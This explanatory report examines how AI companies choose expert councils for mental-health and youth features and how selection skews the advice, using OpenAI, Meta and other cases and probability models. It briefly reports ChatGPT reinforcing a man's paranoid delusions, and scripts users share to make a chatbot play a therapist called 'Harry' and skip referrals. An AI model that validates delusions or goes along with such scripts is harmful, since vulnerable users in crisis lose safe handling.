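# How companies choose the expert councils that advise on sensitive AI features, and what the choice does to the advice

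## The expert councils behind mental-health and youth features

An expert council is a standing group of outside experts who advise a company on its products. Makers of AI chatbots use these councils mainly for features that touch mental health or young users, such as alerts to parents or chatbot replies to someone who mentions suicide. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its council in October 2025. Meta, which runs the assistant Meta AI, introduced one in April 2026. The members are mostly psychologists, physicians and researchers who study how people use technology.

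The company usually chooses the council's members. People outside the company see little of what the members advise, so they often have to judge a feature knowing only that experts were involved. How much that involvement should count depends on who the experts were and what would have happened if they had said no.

OpenAI and Meta both describe their councils as sources of advice or input. A company may follow or set aside advice, but it cannot go ahead with a launch without the consent of a panel that has binding approval. Neither company's announcement mentions a power to approve anything.

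### OpenAI's council and the autumn of 2025

In the last week of August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring, sued OpenAI over his death. It was one of several such stories at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, the Wall Street Journal had just reported on a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions.

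OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, set out a plan for the next 120 days. The company promised parental controls within a month and said it would soon send some conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to its slower "reasoning" models, which followed safety rules more consistently in its own tests. The post also described a council of experts in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction, which OpenAI had begun convening "earlier this year".

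Nine days later, on 11 September, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and antitrust agency, ordered seven companies to hand over information about their chatbots' effects on children (Bloomberg Government, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*, 2025). The FTC used its 6(b) authority, which allows it to run wide-ranging studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The questions covered how the companies make money from user engagement and what they do to limit harm to minors.

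OpenAI named the members of its council on Tuesday 14 October. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon offer "erotica for verified adults" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*, Associated Press). The plan later led to a dispute with the council. The Nightly's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift* reported the two announcements together and described an August interview in which Altman was asked for a decision that was good for the world but not for winning the AI race. He answered that OpenAI had not yet put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT.

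OpenAI publicized the council after the lawsuit, describing it about a week later and naming its members about seven weeks later. The company says it began convening the council earlier in 2025 but gives no month, so the dates suggest, but don't establish, that it assembled the council in response to the lawsuit.

There were eight founding members. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists them all, and OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) adds short biographies:

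- David Bickham is research director of the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and studies how social media use affects young people's mental health.
- Mathilde Cerioli is chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children, and has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.
- Munmun De Choudhury, of Georgia Tech, uses computational methods to study the role of online technologies in mental health.
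- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary is a psychologist at Hunter College and co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics, and creates digital games for mental health.
- David Mohr directs Northwestern University's Center for Behavioral Intervention Technologies, where the research concerns technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety.
- Robert K. Ross began as a paediatrician and later ran The California Endowment, a health foundation.
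- Sara Johansen is at Stanford University.
- Andrew K. Przybylski is at the University of Oxford.

The last two names were missing from OpenAI's page by June 2026. Several members had published views on technology and young people before they joined, and some have ties to companies or nonprofits in the field, both of which are relevant to how to read their advice. None of the six biographies mentions suicide prevention, although the lawsuit concerned a suicide. This is weak evidence of a gap in expertise, since a two-sentence biography may omit relevant work, and OpenAI consults other clinicians on crisis intervention.

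The council grew out of informal consultations. Before appointing them, OpenAI had asked "many of these experts" for advice during 2025, for example while it developed the parental controls. When it made the arrangement formal, it looked for more people from psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and it included several members who know how to build technology for young people.

The council held its first formal session in person the week before the announcement. Members went through OpenAI's current work on wellbeing and met the teams they would advise. The company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how a chatbot should behave in "complex or sensitive situations". Some early discussions were about what wellbeing consists of and how ChatGPT might "empower" people. In September OpenAI had described the council's task as shaping a vision of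 how AI can support wellbeing and help people thrive. Both descriptions are about how to offer ChatGPT well, and neither includes the question of whether some group of people should have it at all.

OpenAI's one concrete example of advice concerns its parental controls, which let a parent link an account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over, switch off features such as memory and chat history, and receive a notification when the system detects acute distress. OpenAI consulted members on which controls to build first and how best to notify parents. It reports that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages so that they would feel caring and respectful to the teenager and the family. The example shows that advice can reach the product, but it is limited, because OpenAI consulted the members individually, during what it elsewhere calls the informal period, and credits them with the order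 of the work and the wording of the messages. It does not say whether anyone argued against notifying parents, or what it would have done if someone had.

In its October announcement, OpenAI says the council's members will advise, ask questions and help define "healthy interactions with AI". It also says it remains responsible for its decisions, having said in September that it "remains accountable". The description of the members' role includes no veto. This is better evidence of the council's limited power than the statement about responsibility, because a company could accept responsibility for its decisions and still give a panel a veto.

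### The Global Physician Network

OpenAI also works with the Global Physician Network, a much larger group of clinicians that is separate from the council. In September 2025, OpenAI said the network had more than 250 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They had spent the previous year on projects such as HealthBench, which tests how well AI systems handle health questions. More than 90 of them, across 30 countries, had contributed to research on how the models should behave in mental-health contexts, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. OpenAI was also adding specialists in eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health.

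The network's work is closer to the product than the council's. Its physicians' input feeds into safety research and model training, and a subset of clinicians and researchers tests how ChatGPT responds in realistic situations. The council advises on the company's broader approach to wellbeing. A physician in the network might therefore judge whether a reply to a suicidal user is sound without hearing about a plan for a new feature. The work has continued. In a 2026 account of ChatGPT's health abilities, OpenAI credited part of the models' progress to physician-led evaluation and said more than 230 million people a week ask it health and wellness questions.

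OpenAI's two announcements from 2025 do not list the physicians, but a few names have surfaced elsewhere. For instance, OpenAI Academy's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026) profiles a paediatrician whom the company identifies as a leader of the network.

### Meta's council

Meta introduced its AI Wellbeing Expert Council in the closing paragraphs of *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, a post mostly about a new tab where supervising parents can see the topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI over the past seven days. The council is to give "ongoing input" on AI experiences for teenagers and help make sure that these "continue to be safe and age-appropriate".

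Some of the council's members come from three groups that already advised Meta, on suicide and self-harm, on youth and on body image. The company also added people with expertise in responsible and ethical AI. It gives some of their affiliations (the National Council for Suicide Prevention and the universities of Michigan, Texas and Southern California, "among others") but does not name them or say how many there are. Meta has at times named some of the advisers from its earlier groups. A 2024 version of Meta's *Working with experts around the world to support our global community* included Craig Bryan of Ohio State University and Ysabel Gerrard of Sheffield University among its experts on suicide and self-harm. Outsiders can therefore guess some of the people Meta had to choose from, but not which of them joined the new council.

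Meta's teams meet the council regularly to present what they are building for teenagers and collect feedback. The company credits the members with "valuable input" on the new tab for parents but does not say what the input was or whether it changed the tab.

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would alert supervising parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. A dedicated AI system picks out the conversations, a person reviews each one before an alert goes out, and in ambiguous cases Meta errs towards telling the parent. The company cites "ongoing consultation" with the council and with two of the older groups, but it describes a separate exercise in far more detail. More than 75 clinicians specialising in teenage mental health reviewed Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts, judging whether the responses suited teenagers and how to improve them. One result,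 according to Meta, was that the assistant should acknowledge a teenager's feelings when pointing to support and should not cut the conversation off too abruptly. Neither post gives comparable detail about the council's own advice.

Meta is plainer about the limits of another of its bodies, the Reality Labs Policy Advisory Council, which was formed in 2021 and advises on virtual-reality and augmented-reality products, including the protection of young users. Meta's *Building products with partnership and accountability* describes the council as "advisory only", with no formal decision-making authority, and on that basis distinguishes it from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta publicly names only the members who have chosen to identify themselves.

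### Other companies

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, has a Safety Advisory Board that covers online safety in general, and its members' specialities include AI. Snap says the board has 19 members, made up of sixteen professionals (academics, technologists, people from safety nonprofits and survivors of online harm) and three young adults. It publishes their names, calls the board independent and says it does not compensate them. Snap selected the young adults from applicants, and one of its stated reasons for choosing them was to make sure that part of the board consisted of "committed Snapchat users", so it openly chose some advisers partly because they like the product.

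Google's nearest equivalent is YouTube's *Youth and Families Advisory Committee*, which dates from 2018 and has 15 named members who "weigh in" on products, policies and services for young people and families. YouTube credits its work with experts for one measure, limits on repeated recommendations of videos on certain topics to teenagers and younger children. The committee's stated subject is YouTube. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced a redesigned help panel for users of Google's Gemini chatbot who may need mental-health support. They wrote that Google had developed it "with clinical experts", whom they did not name. They also mentioned the company's own clinical team, and Jones Bell is a clinical director at Google, but they mentioned no standing council for Gemini.

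Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, gets advice on suicide through the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The association convenes clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts, who share guidance on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Anthropic uses the partnership to inform training, product design and evaluation. This is the only arrangement described here in which someone other than the company brings the experts together, although the company still decides what to do with their guidance. In August 2026 Anthropic also offered grants for independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, held a workshop in March 2026 with AI developers, mental-health organisations, clinicians and people with lived experience. Its *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide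 and Self-Harm Today* draws on that workshop.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the CodeAI council

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It automatically places anyone who gives an age in that range, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in this version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the protections are based on principles for under-18s that draw on developmental science and "guidance from experts". The announcement later refers to research informed by "expert input". It names and quotes a mathematics teacher from Miami and the head of a partner organisation, but it names no wellbeing expert and does not mention the Expert Council. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether the experts were members of the council or other people, or whether any of them objected.

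The partner was CodeAI, the education organisation behind the code.org website. In OpenAI's *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (2026), published the same day, the two organisations promised to "establish a joint advisory council" of experts and leaders on child development, youth public policy and learning science. CodeAI's *Partnering with OpenAI to Prepare the First AI Generation* contains the same commitment. The council is meant to give guidance on emerging risks and help shape the "future development" of ChatGPT for Teens. In August 2026 it had not yet been set up and no members had been named, so it could not have advised, as a council, on the version that teenagers received on the day of the announcement.

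### What the companies disclose

The table compares the bodies using the companies' own pages. "Undisclosed" means that the pages describing a body don't include that information, though its members may know it.

| Body | Who appoints | Names | Pay | Selection criteria | Terms of office | Advice | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | Public | Undisclosed | Fields of expertise only | Undisclosed | One example, in OpenAI's summary | Advisory; OpenAI keeps responsibility |
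| OpenAI Global Physician Network | OpenAI | No list; occasional names | Undisclosed | Specialities only | Undisclosed | General description only | Input to research, training and testing |
| Meta AI Wellbeing Expert Council | Meta | Undisclosed; some affiliations given | Undisclosed | Fields of expertise only | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Input and feedback |
| Meta Reality Labs Policy Advisory Council | Meta | Only members who identify themselves | Undisclosed | Fields of expertise only | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Advisory only, stated outright |
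| Snap Safety Advisory Board | Snap, at least for the young members | Public | Unpaid by Snap | Reasons given for the young members | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Feedback |
| YouTube Youth and Families Advisory Committee | Procedure undisclosed | Public | Undisclosed | Professional backgrounds only | Undisclosed | One example, in YouTube's summary | Members "weigh in" |
| OpenAI and CodeAI joint council (planned, August 2026) | Undisclosed; the two organisations establish it | None yet | Undisclosed | Fields of expertise only | Undisclosed | None yet | Guidance |
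| Microsoft; Character.AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The column for terms of office has the fewest entries. Without fixed terms to check against, outsiders can't tell whether a departing member finished a term, resigned or lost the company's favour. Only Snap addresses pay. Members of the other councils may be paid a lot, a little or nothing, so readers must find out some other way whether those members have a financial reason to please the company.

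In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four research organisations would examine its models' alignment and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication. The page introducing the council has no such rules. Lighter rules may be justified for the council, because its members give opinions, while assessors report findings.

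Readers can use published names to check some of the advisers' links to other companies, even where nothing else is public. Amanda Third of Western Sydney University sits on both Snap's board and YouTube's committee. Michael Rich, who founded and directs the Digital Wellness Lab in Boston, advises Snap, and the lab's research director, David Bickham, advises OpenAI. Justin Patchin and Sameer Hinduja, co-directors of the Cyberbullying Research Center, are on YouTube's committee, and their centre helped Meta write suggested questions for parents to ask teenagers about AI.

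Nobody can run the same check on Meta's AI council. In its July 2026 announcement, Meta quoted Larry Magid, head of the nonprofit ConnectSafely, who had "advocated for this approach" to alerting parents and supported the decision. The announcement does not mention that Magid is on the published list of the Reality Labs council, and readers cannot tell whether he also belongs to the AI Wellbeing Expert Council.

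Some names appear on more than one company's published list, which suggests that several companies draw on the same circle of advisers. This could be because the field is small or because companies prefer experts who are used to working with companies. The lists alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

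## How the choice of members shapes the advice

A company can get friendly advice by consulting experts who already like its plans. A selection effect is the difference between a panel's views and those of the wider field that comes from how the company chose or kept the members, not from anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a country's child psychologists object to a feature. If the company's way of recruiting produces panels on which, on average, a fifth of the members object, the selection effect is 30 percentage points.

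The words "on average" matter because small panels vary by chance. Eight psychologists drawn at random from that evenly divided profession would include exactly four objectors only 27% of the time, so an uneven split alone doesn't show a selection effect.

Selection can produce friendly advice without changing anyone's opinion. Bribery, persuasion and groupthink can produce the same advice, but they change what members think or say. A bribed member says something they don't believe, while a persuaded member comes to agree with the company after listening to it. Groupthink is pressure to agree inside a group, so it can't start until the group exists. In principle, one could detect selection by asking every member's opinion the day before the invitation. If selection is the cause, the members' opinions will already lean towards the company.

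The distinction affects which remedies can work. Publishing members' fees might expose a bribe, but it would reveal nothing about a panel of unpaid enthusiasts. A company can also skew a panel without bad intentions. OpenAI reasonably wanted some council members who knew how to build technology for young people, but people who build such technology probably think better of it than their colleagues do.

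### Six points at which selection acts

Selection can affect which experts are considered, who is invited, who accepts, what the panel is asked, which members stay and what advice is published.

A company has to choose which field to recruit council members from. The careers of researchers who design digital treatments depend partly on technology helping people. Psychiatrists in emergency departments mostly see people for whom something has gone wrong, which may make them more skeptical of technology. The size of a selection effect therefore depends on which field one compares the panel with, and people can reasonably disagree about which comparison is right.

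Invitations narrow the pool further, to people willing to advise the company. The members Meta drew from its older advisory groups had all agreed to advise it before.

Experts also select themselves when they decide whether to accept. Someone who thinks teenagers shouldn't have a chatbot at all may not want to be publicly associated with one or spend time improving its details. So even a company that chose whom to invite by lottery could end up with a sympathetic panel, and it could truthfully say that it had invited critics.

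The question a company asks its panel can keep an objection from coming up. A member of OpenAI's council could answer its questions about parental controls helpfully while thinking the product unfit for teenagers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a clearer example. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared replies from a new model with replies from an older one, GPT-4o, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model. This shows improvement, but a clinician who thought both models unsafe for someone in crisis could have given the same ratings.

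Once the panel is running, a company can shape its advice by renewing the members it finds agreeable. *Beetles, Biased Promotions, and Persistence of False Belief* uses an economic model to study a similar problem in academic promotion. When tenured scientists favour candidates who share their beliefs, a field may never settle on the true theory. The risk is greatest in fields where even an unbiased tenure committee would be unlikely to reject a candidate who held the false theory. Advice on wellbeing looks vulnerable for the same reason, since a company can see at the next meeting whether an adviser is agreeable but may need years to learn whether the adviser was right about a feature.

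Publication comes last. The company usually writes the summary of what its experts thought, and it can leave things out.

A company selects among the council members' opinions when it decides what to ask them and what to publish. Outsiders then see fewer objections than the field would have raised, just as they do when the company selects the members.

### A panel of eight

The effects at different points multiply. Suppose again that half of a large field objects to a feature. Objectors are half as likely as other experts to receive an invitation and, if invited, half as likely to accept. Neither gap is extreme, but together they make an objector a quarter as likely to join. If *q* is the share of objectors in the field and *r* is their relative chance of joining, their expected share of the panel is

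*qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.2.

A randomly recruited panel of eight has about a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸) of including no objectors, compared with about 17% (0.8⁸) for a filtered panel. Objectors would be a majority on 36% of random panels and about 1% of filtered ones.

If the company also renews objectors half as often as other members, the objectors' share falls to about 11%, and the chance that a panel has none rises to 39%.

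These calculations assume that the eight members' views are independent. Suppose instead that the company recruits four pairs of close colleagues who always agree with each other. A random panel then has no objector 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and a filtered one 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Recruiting through a few laboratories can therefore produce an undivided panel fairly often, even when the company doesn't favor friendly laboratories.

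### How much clinicians disagree

A company's choice of experts matters because experts don't all judge alike. More than 170 clinicians from OpenAI's Global Physician Network contributed to the work described in its October 2025 report. The psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 model replies involving serious mental-health situations. OpenAI found that they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

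If the clinicians approved of about half the replies, two of them would agree half the time by chance, so their actual agreement was roughly midway between chance and unanimity. That average could mean that they divided about 85 to 15 on every reply, or that they were unanimous on half of the replies and evenly split on the other half. In the second case, a company that knew how each clinician tended to judge could get almost any verdict it wanted on half of the replies by choosing which clinicians to appoint.

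Choosing different clinicians would change the average verdict only if some are consistently more lenient than others. It wouldn't if the disagreements were mostly mistakes and close calls, and the report doesn't specify whether they were. OpenAI had also picked the conversations for being difficult, which probably lowered agreement. But all the raters already belonged to OpenAI's network, so clinicians in general may disagree more. The raters were also judging single replies. Experts could agree on nearly all of those and still disagree widely about whether a 14-year-old should be having the conversation.

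What an outsider can learn from a panel without dissent also depends on how divided the field is. If half the experts in the field object, a panel of eight with no objectors is 43 times as likely under filtered recruitment as under random recruitment, and an outsider should be very suspicious of it. If only 15% object, such a panel is less than three times as likely under filtered recruitment (71% versus 27%). An outsider therefore needs a survey of experts who aren't on the council before concluding much from its members' agreement.

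### What an outsider should infer

Suppose an outsider thinks a new feature is equally likely to be good or bad, then learns that a panel has endorsed it. By Bayes' rule, the outsider should multiply the odds that the feature is good by the share of good features the panel endorses, divided by the share of bad features it endorses.

A sympathetic panel is one whose members were inclined to favour the product before they were consulted. Suppose such a panel endorses 95% of good features and 70% of bad ones, and that a feature has a 50% chance of being good before the panel reviews it. An endorsement multiplies the odds that the feature is good by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the chance to 58%. An objection is stronger evidence, because the panel objects to 30% of bad features and only 5% of good ones. It makes the odds six to one that the feature is bad, a chance of 86%. The table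 compares this panel with one that has no lean.

| | Sympathetic panel | Panel with no lean |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses good features | 95% | 80% |
| Endorses bad features | 70% | 20% |
| Chance the feature is good after an endorsement | 58% | 80% |
| Chance the feature is bad after an objection | 86% | 80% |
| Share of all features it objects to | 17.5% | 50% |
| How often an outsider who follows its verdict is right | 62.5% | 80% |

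An objection from a sympathetic panel is the most informative verdict in the table, because it comes from people the company picked, but it is also the rarest. These panels usually approve, and their approval is weak evidence for outsiders. They do sometimes object, as OpenAI's council did over erotica.

The rates in the table are invented, and the councils described earlier don't publish records of advice that would let anyone estimate real ones. The results also depend on how sure someone was before hearing the advice. Someone who was already 80% sure that a feature was good would go to 84% if the sympathetic panel endorsed it and drop to 40% if the panel objected.

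The table treats a panel as a single judge. If its eight members judge independently, and each endorses 80% of good features and 20% of bad ones, a unanimous endorsement multiplies the odds that a feature is good by 4⁸, or 65,536. If they instead always reach the same answer, because they trained in the same tradition, read the same studies and sat through the same company presentation, their unanimous endorsement multiplies those odds by only four. Real panels lie somewhere in between, and an outsider can learn little about where from the number of names on a council's page.

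Leaving objections unpublished does more damage. If the company can quote any one of the same eight separate judges, it will find an endorsement for a good feature almost every time, but also for a bad feature 83% of the time. Even a genuine quotation therefore raises the chance that the feature is good only to 55%.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Outsiders could treat it as an objection if a company took every feature to its panel and announced every endorsement. But suppose the company still announces every endorsement but takes only half of its features, chosen without regard to quality, to the sympathetic panel, and doesn't say which. If outsiders knew the panel had objected to a feature, they would put the chance that the feature is bad at 86%. Seeing only silence, they would put it at 55%. OpenAI left readers in roughly this position when it launched ChatGPT for Teens and credited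 expert input without mentioning the council.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a simulation study of the tobacco industry's methods, shows that honest results can mislead when an interested party chooses which ones to pass on. In the model, scientists test a new treatment against an old one, and policy makers learn from the results. A propagandist runs no experiments and passes on only real results that happen to make the better treatment look worse. If the new treatment works 60% of the time and the old one 50%, an honest trial with ten patients will make the new one look worse about 17% of the time, so twenty scientists produce about three such trials per round. Policy makers who hear directly from few scientists can become convinced that the worse treatment is better.

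This strategy sometimes worked better than producing biased research, particularly when the question was hard and many scientists were working on it. The most realistic defence, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, is to gather evidence from as many scientists as possible. The same advice applies to someone who hears from the experts only through the company's announcements, even though members' opinions aren't clinical trials.

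### Calvert and the value of biased advice

The idea that an adviser's bias can make the advice more useful goes back to the political scientist Randall Calvert. His paper *The value of biased information* (1985) modelled a rational decision maker who uses imperfect advice. Under certain reasonable conditions, this person should seek out sources that lean towards what they already favour, even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no value of its own. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

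*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) offers a later model whose logic can be shown with numbers. Suppose a project is worth 6 to a decision maker plus an unknown amount, equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. An adviser knows the amount and says yes or no according to their own leaning. A neutral adviser, with a leaning of 0, says no whenever the amount is negative. After a no, the amount averages −5, so the project is still worth 1 to the decision maker, who goes ahead anyway. An adviser who shares the decision maker's leaning of 6 says no only when the amount is below −6. The amount then averages −8, so the project is worth −2 and the decision maker stops. A keen decision maker who only wants to avoid mistakes therefore does best with an equally keen adviser, who says no only when the decision maker would also reject the project if they knew the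 amount.

This is a respectable reason for a company to choose sympathetic experts, but only if the company wants to learn something. Letterie and Swank then add a parliament that has to be convinced. Its median member has a leaning of −3, so the vote passes only if the unknown amount is expected to be above 3. A "yes" from the keen adviser means that the amount lies between −6 and 10, or 2 on average, which is too low. A neutral adviser's "yes" implies an average of 5, which is enough to win the vote. A decision maker facing doubters therefore has to compromise by choosing an adviser whose views are closer to the doubters'.

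If the public takes the place of parliament, the model implies that a company seeking to reassure worried parents should appoint some known sceptics. In the model, though, parliament knows exactly where each adviser stands. Parents who read that a feature had "expert input" usually don't know the advisers' views, so a company may be able to reassure them without appointing sceptics.

Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, found that a preference for like-minded advisers tends to reinforce what someone already believes, and that the bias can become permanent if information is hard to get. A company that picks sympathetic experts for Calvert's reason may therefore become overconfident.

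When people know an adviser's leaning, they seem to allow for it. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that a newspaper's endorsement of a US presidential candidate moved fewer voters when it matched the paper's known politics. According to Brown University's summary, *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011), the Dallas Morning News's predictable endorsement persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch to George W. Bush. Surprising endorsements by the Chicago Sun-Times, for Bush, and the Denver Post, for Al Gore, each persuaded about 3%.

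Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, had 201 people guess whether a ball drawn from an urn was blue or red after consulting one of two experts. An informed expert always told the truth, while an uninformed one always named the colour it favoured. If an expert who favoured blue said "red", the ball was therefore certainly red, yet participants still guessed blue 14.5% of the time even in the condition where they handled this best. Overall, they reacted too little to advice that went against an expert's bias and too much to advice that fitted it. Outsiders who made the same mistake with a council sympathetic to the company would give too much weight to its endorsements and too little to its objections. Unlike the participants, who were told their experts' biases, outsiders would first have to know that the council was sympathetic.

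### Industrial selection

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in 2017 that a company can shift the conclusions of a whole scientific field by choosing whom to fund, with every scientist remaining honest. They called this industrial selection. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, set out how the model works:

1. Twenty scientists investigate two options, one slightly better than the other. In one set of runs, the better option succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 45%.
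2. Each scientist has a method with its own built-in tilt, which the model draws from a bell curve. A wider curve means that the field's methods are more diverse.
3. Scientists try the option they currently believe in, then update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.
4. A company funds scientists whose methods are likely enough to give results that suit it. The money makes them more productive.
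5. Over time, some scientists leave the field and others enter.

The company's funding quickly moved the community away from agreement on the better option, even when the amounts were small. The effect was stronger when scientists used more diverse methods, because the company had more to choose from. An independent funder that rewarded productive scientists strengthened it further, because the company's money had made the scientists it favoured productive. It helped if the independent funder ignored industry-funded work when judging productivity, though a real funder may struggle to identify that work.

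The case behind the model concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats, which often precede heart attacks. Some researchers thought that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent deaths, and others doubted it. Both groups were doing legitimate research. Companies funded studies that measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which they did, but not studies that counted deaths. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, US regulators approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1985, and a trial that did count deaths began in 1987. It enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the investigators stopped the trial after following patients for an average of ten months, because those taking flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo.

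The case shows that a company can get the evidence it wants by choosing among honest methods. But we can't tell from it how much of the harm the funding caused, since many doctors might have believed in the drugs anyway.

Companies can also select members by research topic. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* recounts how a tobacco industry research body supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The industry benefited because his findings drew attention away from cigarettes. A company could benefit in much the same way by filling its council with excellent researchers who study how to word messages to parents, if their advice drew attention away from other questions about the feature.

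Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance which way each scientist leans, which no real company could know. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company starts without this knowledge and learns from the results of the scientists it funds. The company still disrupted the field's agreement, and where methods were very diverse it could lead the field to the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. The objection is weaker for expert councils, because a company can read experts' published opinions before inviting them.

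Councils also differ from research fields in that a seat doesn't obviously make a member more productive, and nobody has shown that councils change what the wider profession thinks. The closest parallel is with the productivity-minded funder. If serving on one company's council makes an expert look like a natural choice for the next, other companies will repeat the first company's selection without meaning to. The overlap between Snap's and YouTube's lists of advisers is consistent with this, but it could have other explanations.

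Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market restrain industrial selection by limiting the diversity of methods. An equivalent rule for councils would have someone other than the company set the question the experts must answer.

### Why a company might want advisers who disagree

Economic theory also gives companies a selfish reason to appoint people who disagree with them. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker and an adviser who want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts. The adviser chooses how much effort to put into looking for evidence, and can show or hide any that turns up but can't fake it.

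An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker has two reasons to look harder for evidence than a like-minded one. They think the decision maker is wrong and expect the evidence to prove it. They also know that if they present no evidence, the decision maker will suspect them of hiding something inconvenient and move further from their view. But advisers who disagree do hide evidence against their own view, so a like-minded adviser would be better if effort didn't matter.

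Che and Kartik prove that when effort matters, the best adviser is someone who disagrees at least a little, because a slight difference of opinion leads to noticeably more work and hardly any hiding of evidence. This holds for differences about the facts. An adviser who shares the decision-maker's beliefs but wants a slightly different outcome doesn't expect the evidence to move the decision their way, so has less reason to look for it. By this reasoning, a company would gain from a psychologist who wants ChatGPT to be good for teenagers and suspects that it isn't.

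The result compares equally able advisers, but real candidates differ in ability. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between an ally who knows less and a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. The leader may drop the ally to keep the informed adviser truthful, but drops the informed adviser if that adviser's bias is large enough. The result also depends on the adviser doing research. A council member who attends a few meetings a year and comments on slides may put in little effort whatever they believe, while a clinician who rates hundreds of replies has a much better chance of finding something the company missed.

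In Che and Kartik's model, advisers can also lose the motivation for this extra effort to find evidence if the decision maker delegates the decision to them, because they no longer need to persuade anyone or dispel suspicion. A veto delegates only part of a decision, and the model doesn't show how much of the extra effort would remain.

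## Experts who object to the product itself

When an expert objects, the company needs to know whether the objection is to a feature or to the product itself. One psychologist might dislike a chatbot's memory because it could lead teenagers to treat the chatbot as a friend, but would accept the product if the company changed or removed the memory. A colleague who objects to the product itself might think that teenagers shouldn't have the chatbot however the company designs it, and would be satisfied only if the company kept them from using it.

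One way to tell whether an expert objects to a feature or to the product itself is to ask what change would make the launch acceptable. Only someone who objects to a feature can name one, though some experts' answers don't fit either description well.

### Three hard cases

A suicide-prevention specialist might agree to advise a company only if it bars certain uses. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now and wants limits of roughly this kind. She wants chatbots to refuse all advice on suicide methods and to act as "bridges" to human help, not as therapists. A specialist who insists that the chatbot never act as a therapist seems to object to a feature rather than to the product itself, because the rest of the chatbot may stay.

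But the company may not be able to enforce the ban. Whiteside described scripts that suicidal people share online to make a chatbot act as a therapist called "Harry" and not refer the user to professionals. If no design reliably prevents this, the specialist must either accept an imperfect ban or conclude that vulnerable people shouldn't have the chatbot. The company can't tell from the original condition which the specialist would choose. The condition is also about the specialist's own involvement, and a person can refuse to advise on a product without thinking the company should withhold it.

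A researcher who thinks the evidence is too weak for a launch is harder to classify. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, led a study that found inconsistencies in how three chatbots answered questions about suicide. In remarks carried by DRG News (2025), he called OpenAI's and Meta's new protections for teenagers "incremental steps" and said that independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards were missing. He didn't call for a halt. If a researcher did call for one on the same grounds, no change to the design would satisfy them, because their complaint would be about the evidence. But a good trial could change their mind, so they wouldn't be objecting to the product "however it is designed" either.

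It's best to treat this as a demand for evidence. It is an objection to the product only if the researcher sets a standard that no feasible study could meet. Otherwise the company can respond by testing the product on a small group first. But on launch day the researcher and the outright opponents would both say no, and a company that recorded only their answers would confuse the two positions.

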